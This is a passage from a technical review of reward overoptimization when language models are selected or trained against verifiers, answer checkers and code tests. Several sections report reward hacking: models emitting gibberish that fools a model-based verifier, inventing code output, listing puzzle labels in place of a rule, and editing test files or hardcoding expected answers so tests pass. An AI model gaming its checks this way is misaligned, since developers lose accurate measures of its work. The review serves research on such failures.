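| Study, on GSM8K | Language model | Verifier | Samples where gains ended | KL by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | GPT-3, 6 billion parameters | Trained on correctness labels | 400, then a fall | 5.0 nats |
| Hosseini and colleagues | LLaMA2, 7 billion | Trained on correctness labels | 4 | 0.6 nats |
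| Hosseini and colleagues | LLaMA2, 7 billion | Trained with DPO | About 16, then a plateau | 1.8 nats |
| Brown and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion | Off-the-shelf reward model | About 100, then a plateau | 3.6 nats |

These figures are enough to rule out a characteristic stopping point for GSM8K. We can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from the verifier and how much from the language model, because both changed between studies, as did the sampling settings and the selection of test problems. The figure of 4 may also be partly due to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small number of added weights. Hosseini and colleagues trained their verifiers this way and note that the outcome verifier did relatively poorly in this setting.

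Their study is more useful for comparing tasks, because they also applied the same methods to MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems. They say the DPO verifier levels off from 16 candidates without distinguishing between mathematics and code, which is some evidence that the point carries over. But "16 or more" is a coarse reading of a curve that flattens gradually, and a point where gains fade isn't a peak. For the outcome verifier, they report only that it did worse than the DPO verifier above 16 candidates on MBPP. Its accuracy could still have been rising, so comparing this 16 with the 4 from GSM8K doesn't show that code peaks later. The starting models may also differ, since the first MBPP solutions came from CodeLLaMA, a version of the model specialized for code.

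### Harder problems and unfamiliar ones

A verifier can also score solutions before they are finished. In *beam search*, the language model writes K candidate versions of the next step, the verifier scores the partial solutions, and the program keeps the best b and extends each one in several ways. This repeats until b complete solutions remain. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared this with sampling b solutions independently.

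The experiments tested two kinds of verifier with Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. An outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and a process reward model judges whether each step is correct. Search guided by a verifier did better than independent sampling when it returned few solutions, but worse when it returned many. On GSM8K, search with the process reward model started more than 20 percentage points ahead, but it was behind once the number of solutions reached 16, and about 5 points behind at 32. On MATH, independent sampling overtook search with the outcome value model at only 4 solutions.

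The gap also grew with difficulty. The next table shows the lead or deficit in coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath with the outcome value model. MATH grades its problems from level 1 to level 5. For each of the last two rows, the researchers left problems of that level out of the training data.

| Problems | Lead with 1 solution | Lead with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 11.6 | −3.1 |
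| Level 2 | 23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | 21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | 17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 | 7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 4, unseen in training | 14.1 | −25.8 |
| Level 5, unseen in training | 1.2 | −32.8 |

The deficits were even larger with the process reward model, but leaving a level out of training added only one or two points to them.

Guided search kept improving as it returned more solutions, but more slowly than independent sampling, so its loss in this comparison does not mean it passed a gold reward peak. The comparison also uses coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right. Someone without the answer key would still have to pick out that solution.

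Another experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closer to overoptimization. They kept 8 partial solutions at each step but increased the number of candidates from which the verifier chose them. This stricter selection failed to improve coverage and in some cases reduced it. They traced the failed searches with the outcome value model and found that 77 to 89 per cent failed because the verifier discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

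They then weakened the selection by choosing survivors at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to survive. A temperature setting controls how much the scores matter, and at a temperature of 10 all candidates are almost equally likely to survive. They measured how much more often at least one promising partial solution survived under random selection than under strict ranking.

| Temperature | GSM8K | MATH | Level 5, unseen in training |
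|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 points | 2.8 points | 5.3 points |
| 1 | 2.0 points | 5.4 points | 10.3 points |
| 10 | 1.6 points | 6.1 points | 11.2 points |

Of the three settings, the intermediate one did best on GSM8K, while the one that almost ignored the verifier did best on MATH and the unseen level 5 problems. The best amount of optimization was therefore lower on the harder and less familiar problems, even though the language model and the method stayed the same. Part of the gain from almost ignoring the verifier may come from variety, since eight partial solutions chosen at random are less likely to all repeat one mistake. Still, a developer who tuned the selection on GSM8K and moved to competition problems would have relied too much on the verifier.

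In the earlier calculation, lowering p alone delayed the peak. The two results are compatible if harder problems also produce more errors that the verifier scores highly.

### Comparing many reward models on one task

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, kept the problems fixed and varied the reward model. They tested 14 public reward models on MATH500, a 500-problem test set drawn from MATH, using solutions from two language models, MetaMath-Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024, or 5.9 nats, and measured gold reward as accuracy against the answer key.

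For each reward model they fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the gold and proxy curves. They then defined the *degree of overoptimization* as

γ = ∫ |f(d) − g(d)| dd / ∫ f(d) dd

where f is the gold curve, g the proxy curve and d the square root of KL, with both integrals running over the measured range. A γ of zero means that the two curves coincide. But γ doesn't give the location of a peak, or even show that one exists. If gold reward rose steadily at half the rate of the proxy, γ would be 1 although gold reward never fell.

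With MetaMath-Mistral, γ ranged from 0.42 to 0.99. Reward models with a low γ also chose better answers from 64 samples, both on MATH500 and on translated problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. Measuring γ on one set of mathematics problems could therefore help to select a reward model for another set, but it would not show where to stop optimizing.

Ranking the 14 reward models by their published γ values gives almost the same order for both language models, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the reward model matters more to overoptimization than the language model does. Kim and colleagues also calculated γ with a strong reward model as the gold reward instead of the answer key. In the Llama figures, the answer-key value is 1.76 times this second value for 12 of the other 13 reward models. The definition of γ gives no obvious reason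 for a constant ratio, so the Llama figures should be treated with some caution.

In the same figures, ArmoRM, the reward model that Brown and colleagues used, ranks tenth of the 14 when Llama 3 8B Instruct writes the solutions. A better verifier might therefore have kept improving beyond 100 samples instead of plateauing as theirs did.

The gains depended heavily on the optimizer. With MetaMath-Mistral, accuracy on MATH500 ranged from 26.2 to 56.2 per cent across the reward models when each chose the best of 64 solutions. After PPO training with ten of the same reward models, it ranged only from 26.0 to 30.2 per cent. γ still correlated with the PPO results (r² above 0.7), so the better reward models mostly stayed better. But the gain from selection didn't predict the size of the gain from training, even with the same task, reward model and language model. The PPO results are single scores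 rather than curves, so they don't show whether any run had passed its peak.

Measuring γ for one reward model takes over 500,000 scored solutions, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that would predict it with less computation. The usual benchmark checks whether a reward model prefers a correct solution to an incorrect one. When they paired correct solutions by people with incorrect ones by GPT-4, as a popular benchmark does, the results had almost no relation to γ (r² of 0.03 with MetaMath-Mistral). The human solutions were much shorter, so a reward model could score well by preferring shorter solutions. The best design, with an r² of 0.94, compared three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models and required every correct one to outscore every incorrect one.

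However, that design wasn't the best predictor of PPO results. One benchmark had a correlation close to 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO performance, while others exceeded 0.83 with PPO performance. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a benchmark purely for its agreement with γ, which they measured with best-of-n. They also tried their benchmark design on code and safety, but compared it with accuracy at n = 16 and didn't measure γ, so the study doesn't show whether a reward model that resists overoptimization in mathematics also does so in other domains.

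### Verifiers that write out their checks

The verifiers described so far read a solution and output a score. A *generative verifier* first writes an explanation of whether the solution is correct, then gives a verdict. It can do this several times for the same solution and use the average verdict as the score.

In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as a verifier and tested it on 128 MATH problems, with up to 256 solutions per problem and 32 checks per solution. The verifier beat majority voting at any given number of solutions, and matched its result with a quarter as many. The relative improvement was largest on hard problems, at up to 30 per cent. Yu and colleagues had found that their verifiers did the most damage on hard problems, but they compared coverage with that of independent sampling, a much stricter standard than majority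 voting when correct solutions are rare.

When Singhi and colleagues counted the computation spent on checking answers, the verifier needed 8 times as much computation as majority voting to match it, and 128 times as much to gain 3.8 per cent over the best voting result. A developer might therefore run out of computation before reaching any peak in true reward.

They don't report a decline within this range, which is encouraging, but 256 solutions is only 4.5 nats. Accuracy with the verifier Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021 was also still improving at that point. More checks per solution should reduce random errors in the verdicts, making it less likely that a wrong solution is chosen by luck. More checks can't correct a mistake the verifier makes every time it reads the same flawed argument, and a larger sample would contain more arguments of that kind.

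## Mathematics and logic puzzles trained with an answer checker

The verifiers in the last section were used only to choose among finished solutions. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the reward usually comes from a program that checks the final answer against a key.

If the answer checker never makes a mistake and developers want only correct final answers, the proxy reward and the gold reward are identical, so one can't fall while the other rises. Proxy errors therefore can't cause the gold reward to peak, however long training lasts.

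Accuracy can still decline for other reasons. The model may overfit its training problems, or training may become unstable, in which case both rewards fall together. Developers may also care about something the checker ignores, and their gold reward then differs from the checker's verdict. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), for example, notes that such checkers reward a correct final answer even when the reasoning behind it is invalid. If developers want valid reasoning, the checker is accepting an error in those cases, and the gold reward can again peak and then fall.

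Real answer checkers make mistakes, mostly by rejecting right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on a fixed set of responses. More than 99 per cent of the answers they passed were right, but on average they rejected 14 per cent of the right answers, often because of an unexpected format. The few wrong answers that a checker passes can still follow a pattern that a model could learn. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, mentions a checker that passes answers that are off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more.

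### Long runs on competition problems

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 7,400 steps, which took 100,000 GPU-hours. They used no KL penalty. They set aside 1,000 of their 53,000 problems and measured the pass rate on these every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each.

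They describe the pass rate R after C GPU-hours with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, M the computation needed for half the total gain, and B the steepness. When A is above R₀, this curve can only rise. The researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the second half of the run stayed close to its prediction, so any decline was small at most. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school competition, also kept improving. A much larger model behaved the same way over 7,100 steps.

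This is good evidence that a long run can avoid a peak, but it comes from a recipe the researchers chose for its stability. Some settings they tried became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours. With small batches, accuracy on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while accuracy on the held-out problems was still rising. ProRL, an earlier long run, also brought large gains over about 2,000 steps, but Khatri and colleagues note that its developers used a KL penalty and resets to keep it stable.

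The ceiling A also depended on the training recipe. In one comparison with the same checker and problems, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A plateau alone therefore doesn't show that a checker accepts wrong answers. To attribute the plateau to the checker, researchers need a second run that differs only in using an exact checker.

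### Errors planted in an exact checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues made that comparison in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). Their task was adding and subtracting decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They planted chosen errors in the program's verdicts and used the original verdicts as the gold reward.

Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B were trained for 500 steps. Each step used 64 new problems, so memorizing answers couldn't help, and the model gave four responses to each problem. The next table shows the share of 500 new sums that each model solved on a single attempt.

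| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects responses that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects responses that lack this marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Passes answers within 10 per cent of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
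| Passes answers within 100 per cent of the correct one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic rejections mostly just delayed learning. When the checker rejected a certain format, the models learned to avoid it and then improved as usual. They did so even when the checker rejected every response in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo got past the language detector by adding repetitive words. But when training has a fixed length, a delay can lower the final score. OLMo ended 13.5 points below the exact-checker run when the checker rejected half of its correct answers at random.

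Consistently accepting certain kinds of wrong answer did much more damage. If the correct answer is 79.637, a 10 per cent tolerance passes anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. By about step 50, the checker was passing nearly all of the models' wrong answers. The training algorithm compares four responses to the same problem, so it learns nothing when all four pass. Accuracy then levelled off well below the level reached with the exact checker. Reducing the tolerance from 100 to 10 per cent raised accuracy by only two to four points, since the models could learn to land inside either range.

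Rewarding "Certainly" also produced a plateau. The models began with "Certainly!" and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Rewarding "python" led them to write code they couldn't run and then invent its output. In one example, the model gave −33.054 for the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637.

The "python" runs ended far below their starting accuracy. The pattern of plateaus and collapses held across three random seeds and in a shorter test with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

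Two other training algorithms gave similar results, except that under one of them, Dr. GRPO, accuracy with the near-miss checker levelled off and then declined slightly after about step 200. This produced a shallow peak instead of the plateau seen with the first algorithm.

Even training with the exact checker may have slightly reduced the share of sums that Qwen could solve at least once in 16 attempts. The share was 93.8 per cent before training, with sampling set to favour the more probable words, and 91.0 per cent after. A possible reason is that the checker rewards each response separately, so it doesn't reward the model for keeping a variety of approaches. The evidence for a loss is weak, though, because the untrained Qwen reached only 86.2 per cent with ordinary sampling, and OLMo's share rose from 81.0 to 96.2 per cent.

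### Why one word gave a plateau and another a collapse

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with two quantities. The *initial trigger frequency* is how often the starting model produces the rewarded pattern. The *conditional advantage* measures whether responses with that pattern tend to be correct.

The training algorithm calculates an *advantage* for each response by subtracting the average reward for the same problem and dividing by the standard deviation. Responses with a positive advantage become more probable. Let A\*(y) be the advantage of response y when an exact checker assigns the rewards. The conditional advantage of a pattern t is then

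C(t) = the average of A\*(y) over all sampled responses y that contain t

Suppose one of four responses to a problem is correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct response has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong response has −0.5. If the pattern appears in the correct response and one wrong response, its conditional advantage is 0.5. If it appears only in two wrong responses, its conditional advantage is −0.5.

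To test the explanation, the researchers trained OLMo3-7B in about 60 separate runs, each with a different three-word phrase planted in the checker. Before these runs, each phrase appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of the model's responses. Four of these phrases illustrate the main outcomes.

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
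| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with correct answers led to plateaus, whether they were common or rare. Frequency mattered more for phrases associated with wrong answers. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, and the model learned to repeat the prompt endlessly without answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the trained model solved the sums without using it.

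The checker passes any response that contains the phrase or is correct. If the phrase is rare enough, the model probably learns to answer correctly first, and using the phrase then adds little reward. But even the rare phrases in this experiment occurred about once in 20 responses, so the results don't show what happens with a trigger that a model finds once in a million attempts during a much longer run.

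The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how much it reduced final accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers kept only one half of the near-miss range. For a correct answer of 100, for example, a checker might pass answers from 100 to 110 instead of from 90 to 110. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first but led to lower final accuracy, especially for OLMo, probably because the correct answer sits at the edge of the accepted range, so training pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate.

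Making an accepted error less reliable helped. When "python" earned a pass only 80 per cent of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100, so a developer who stopped at the first decline would have missed the recovery. At 50 per cent, the models did not exploit the word at all.

The effect of a faulty checker also depends on the starting model. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python", so that checker error had no effect. But rewarding near-misses now caused a collapse at every tolerance they tried except 0.01 per cent, whereas the same sums and the same rule for accepting errors had produced a plateau in the earlier model. The instruction-trained model could already produce nearly correct answers,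 so the faulty checker put little pressure on it to make them exact.

Occasional use of the exact checker can limit the damage. When it was used on one step in ten, runs that had otherwise plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Checkers that are themselves language models

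A checker that compares answers by fixed rules may reject "180 minutes" when the answer key has "3 hours". Huang and colleagues tried to recover such answers by having a small language model recheck every rejected response. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems and, at each saved checkpoint, used GPT-4o's judgments of the responses to 1,000 training problems as the gold reward. In a separate check, GPT-4o agreed closely with human graders.

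With rules alone, the best average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0 per cent. Adding an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters raised it to 57.3 per cent, and the proxy and gold rewards stayed close together throughout training.

The researchers then fine-tuned the same small model to be a better verifier. On a fixed set of difficult responses, the share of correct answers it recognized rose from 49 to 62 per cent, and the share of the answers it passed that were correct rose from 68 to 73 per cent. But in training with this verifier, the proxy reward diverged from the gold reward after about 450 iterations, and the gold reward later fell steeply. The best checkpoint reached only 55.6 per cent. The trained model had learned to output a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier would pass.

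This is a full gold reward peak, on problems where the rule-based checker produced none. It also shows that a verifier can become more accurate on a fixed set of responses while becoming less safe to optimize against.

Testing the verifiers with deliberately bad responses didn't fully explain the difference either. The fine-tuned verifier passed more meaningless symbols than the off-the-shelf one (30 per cent against 24 per cent) but less gibberish (11 per cent against 21 per cent). Huang and colleagues suggest that the models they trained weren't strong enough to exploit the off-the-shelf verifier. But both runs started from the same Qwen model, so the model's strength alone can't explain why only one run went wrong.

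Luck may be part of the explanation. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model judged answers to MATH problems. Five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly onto empty responses, though they differed only in random seed. A developer who tried only one or two of those seeds might have concluded that the task had no peak.

The kind of verifier also matters. The off-the-shelf and fine-tuned verifiers both write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Huang and colleagues also trained with xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict directly. Almost none of the deliberately bad responses had fooled it. During training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the gold reward, and accuracy didn't collapse. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading response more opportunities to influence the verdict.

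### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

When problems have no answer key, developers may use the model's own answers instead. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses to each problem and marked a response correct if its final answer matched the most common one.

This works at first because a model's most common answer is right more often than its average answer. But the reward is highest when all responses agree, and the simplest way to do that is to give the same answer to every problem.

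The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, and tested it on three other sets. The self-trained model's accuracy at first rose about as fast as that of a model trained with a real answer key. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 per cent of the other model's final accuracy, and then collapsed, while the other model kept improving. By step 1,200 the self-trained model was producing incoherent text followed by the answer 1, whatever the problem.

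They used the same method and starting model with other training problems, which allows a rare comparison of when the decline begins. The step counts in the next table are calculated from the number of problems and the standard batch of 16 per step.

| Training problems | Number of problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 17,398 | Peak at about 400–600 steps, then collapse |
| Easiest third of DAPO | About 5,800 | No collapse in three passes, or about 1,090 steps |
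| MATH | 12,000 | Collapse only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps |
| AIME, 1983–2023 | 919 | No collapse in ten passes, or about 570 steps |

A developer who moved from MATH to DAPO and kept the same stopping point would have trained far past the peak, even though both sets contain mathematics problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that collapse comes sooner on hard problems, where agreeing is easier to learn than solving. In support of this, training on the easiest third of DAPO passed 600 steps without a decline. The AIME result is weaker evidence, because that run may have been too short. With a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, training again collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH.

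The peak carried over between test sets. During the DAPO run, accuracy on all the held-out sets peaked at nearly the same step, and labels for 1 per cent of DAPO were enough to find a good stopping point for the other sets. This may depend on how complete the collapse was, because a model that answers 1 to everything loses accuracy on every test at once. A subtler fault, such as rounding too early, could hurt one kind of problem long before another.

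A developer could also see signs of the collapse without an answer key, because the proxy reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped as accuracy began to fall.

Training was much more stable when Shafayat and colleagues used the starting model's majority answers as labels and kept them fixed throughout. The model could no longer make an answer count as correct by repeating it, and it reached about the same accuracy as with changing labels.

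Longer experiments suggest that collapse may be easier to postpone than to avoid. According to Gupta and Joshi, He and colleagues (2026) studied several rewards based on a model's own outputs, and all of them eventually led to collapse on large training sets, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 1,500 steps on MATH, because the number of problems per step and the learning rate can differ.

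### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

A checker can work exactly as specified and still fail to serve the purpose of the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies logic puzzles about trains. The model receives descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must find a rule that explains the labels, such as "A train is eastbound if it carries a red car."

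A correct rule can be worded in many ways, so the checker runs the proposed rule on the trains in the puzzle and tests whether it produces the right labels, rather than comparing the answer with a key. But a response that only lists the labels, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound", also passes, although it contains no rule.

Helff and colleagues built a stricter checker that first renames all the trains and cars. A real rule still works because it refers to properties such as colour, but a list of labels fails because train 0 no longer has that name.

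The researchers used both checkers to look for label lists in the answers of existing models. GPT-5-mini gave none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models they tested, 458 of the 498 cases came from the harder half of the puzzles. The GPT-4 models and Ministral, which the researchers class as not trained with RLVR, gave none. These models differ from GPT-5 in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that RLVR is the cause.

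Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of the same model, one with the original checker and one with the stricter checker. When they trained with the original checker, a gap between the two checkers' scores opened midway through training and kept growing, while the gap stayed near zero with the stricter checker. Gupta and Joshi put the start of the gap at about step 250 and describe the true reward as levelling off from there, so the true reward reached a plateau rather than a peak.

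The renaming test works for these puzzles, but it wouldn't catch a wrong sum or an unsound proof. Still, the same pattern appeared with the decimal sums and the competition problems. In all three cases, researchers kept the problems and the starting model the same, and changing the checker alone turned steady improvement into a plateau or a collapse. Mathematics therefore has no single point where gold reward peaks. Even if gold reward never peaked in a run with an answer key, it could peak on the same problems with a different checker.

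## Code rewarded by visible tests and judged by hidden ones

The visible tests for a programming task cover only a few inputs, so some wrong programs pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

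A weak test suite differs from a noisy one because a wrong program that passes it will pass every time a model writes it. Suppose a noisy checker passes every correct program and also passes wrong ones one time in ten, at random. A correct program then earns ten times as much reward on average as any wrong one, so training favours it in the long run. Now suppose instead that one wrong program in ten passes every time and the others never do. Those programs earn as much as a correct one however often the model tries them, so the error doesn't average out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work in which random errors in up to 15 per cent of verdicts did little harm to training, but that result doesn't cover errors that repeat.

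### Two test suites on the same tasks

Zhang's experiment comes closest to directly testing the effect of repeated errors. It used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks in two arms, rewarding programs for passing the original tests in one arm and the extra tests in the other. The tasks, random seeds, settings and computation were the same in both arms. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps, with no KL penalty. Zhang then tested the models on 292 other tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, and judged all the programs by extra tests.

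After 400 steps, the models trained on the extra tests solved 0.20 percentage points more of the held-out tasks than the models trained on the original tests. The 95 per cent upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set before collecting data. During training, though, the models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward. A developer who watched only the reward would have overestimated them, but their accuracy on the held-out tasks was barely lower.

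The gap looks less negligible relative to the total gain. Both arms improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, or about 2 points overall, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. The experiment rules out large damage, but the weak tests could still have prevented a fair part of the possible improvement.

Accepted errors made up 14.5 per cent of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last, with no clear upward trend. (Elsewhere the paper puts their share of rewarded programs at 8.8 per cent, so the trend is more certain than the level.)

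Accepted errors could have become more common during training, because the reward sometimes favoured them. Training compared programs for the same task in groups of eight. In 12 per cent of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was an accepted error, so all the reinforcement went to errors. In groups with both accepted errors and correct programs, the two earned the same reward.

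Zhang's explanation is that training selected errors the models already made and didn't teach them new ones. Samples from the untrained models support this. For 9 of the 11 recurring errors Zhang examined, the typical wrong output was at least as common before training as after, among samples that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones.

The errors also had little in common. The largest recurring source produced 55 confirmed wrong programs, all different. This may be the main reason exploitation didn't grow, since a bug that passes the tests for one task usually earns no reward on the next. In Egashira and colleagues' decimal sums, by contrast, near-misses passed on every problem, and even a model with 1.7 billion parameters soon exploited that.

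### Finding weak tests before training

Zhang also tried to predict which tasks would produce accepted errors. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This audit ranked the tasks well. On the 77 training tasks it flagged, 45.9 per cent of rewarded programs were accepted errors, compared with 2.1 per cent on the other 173.

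About half of the accepted errors also came from 18 tasks, so a developer could remove many by repairing a few test suites. But 16 samples can miss a weakness. During training, accepted errors appeared on 74 tasks that the audit had classed as clean.

Two other small models gave similar results.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
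| Rank correlation between the audit and accepted errors in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of accepted errors on flagged tasks | 44 points | 46 points | 34 points |
| Trend in accepted errors over 400 steps | Flat | Slight decline | Flat |
| Accepted errors that Zhang confirmed as wrong code | 48% | 45% | 63% |

The audit shows where accepted errors will occur but didn't reliably predict harm. On flagged held-out tasks, the extra tests made the Qwen model 1.6 points better and the DeepSeek model 1.4 points worse.

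To see whether 400 steps were too few, Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models again from the start for 800 steps, with three seeds per arm. Groups in which every passing program was an accepted error didn't become more common in either model. The DeepSeek runs were precise enough to detect a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama runs were less precise and would probably have missed a rise of four points over the whole run.

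Weak tests therefore inflated the reward without causing a visible peak in this range. Zhang limits the claim to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short tasks and the training lengths tested. The longer runs also reused the same 250 tasks, so they couldn't show whether other tasks behave differently.

### Longer runs and harder problems

The effects of different test suites can take thousands of training steps to appear. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports six reinforcement learning runs on code with different levels of test coverage. At step 400, the models' programs failed in nearly the same ways. By step 3,600, the runs had separated, in order of test coverage, along a trade-off between wrong answers and programs that exceeded their resource limits, and by step 6,400 they were further apart. This separation doesn't necessarily mean that gold reward peaked, since a model can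 exchange one kind of failure for the other without solving fewer problems.

Better tests have also helped more on competition problems than they did in Zhang's experiment. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports that better tests in the reward improved a 32-billion-parameter model's results on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) reports a benefit after only 65 steps, although its runs also differed in the software that executed the programs. Weak tests can slow improvement without reversing it, so neither result implies a peak in true reward.

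Another way to loosen the reward is to give partial credit for the share of tests passed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with rewarding only programs that pass every test. In the main comparison, partial credit gave faster progress at first, but after 768 steps the two models were almost equal, solving 40.9 and 40.6 per cent of new problems on a single attempt. With a different starting model, Qwen3-4B, partial credit ended 2.2 points behind.

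Li and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to a weak link between how many tests a program passes and how close it is to being correct. A nearly correct program with one small mistake can fail most tests, and a crude shortcut can pass most of them, in which case partial credit reinforces the shortcut. The learning curves for the two rewards still converged, and the mismatch didn't cause a collapse within those 768 steps.

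### A trick that works on every task

Exploitation grew quickly when one trick could earn the reward on every problem. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models puzzles that required combining a list of numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and a space for the answer, and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both.

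The proxy reward is whether the returned test passes. The gold reward checks the answer against the original puzzle, so it is exact. In one puzzle, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target was 57. A 3-billion-parameter model could only reach 175, so it changed the target to 175. Another model rewrote the test so that any answer would pass.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on the proxy reward plus a small reward for correct formatting. Six improved at the puzzles. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to tamper with the files, and their gold reward levelled off when the tampering began.

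In a second experiment, the models first learned from about 15,600 worked examples by OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers had kept every example that passed the returned test, including roughly 190 (1.2 per cent) that contained tampering. During the reinforcement learning that followed, several models learned to tamper within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached tampering rates of 80 to 90 per cent, and their gold reward fell as tampering increased. Llama 3.1 8B hardly tampered.

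The researchers then removed the tampered examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Tampering stayed near zero, and the model eventually solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles. The puzzles, tests and training algorithm were the same in both runs, so whether gold reward collapsed depended on about 190 examples the model had seen before reinforcement learning.

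When Khalifa and colleagues used sets of 2,000 examples, three smaller models started tampering earlier if 10 or 20 per cent of the examples contained tampering than if 5 per cent did. A developer who changed the examples therefore couldn't safely reuse a stopping point, even on the same puzzles.

Changing the reward can also limit the problem. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment and a set of demonstrations, 10 per cent of which contained tampering. Models trained on the proxy reward alone quickly learned to exploit it. Models also rewarded for resembling the demonstrations tampered little and were nearly as accurate as a model trained directly on the gold reward. The method relies on most demonstrations being honest.

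Models that learned to exploit tests in training also did so on tasks outside the training set. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests. Of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that passed these tests, 4 per cent exploited them before any of this training and 41 per cent did after it. The method also changed, with most of these programs storing the expected answers instead of rewriting the test. A developer who had found little exploitation on HumanEval could therefore find much more after training the model on other tasks.

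### Sampling until a program passes

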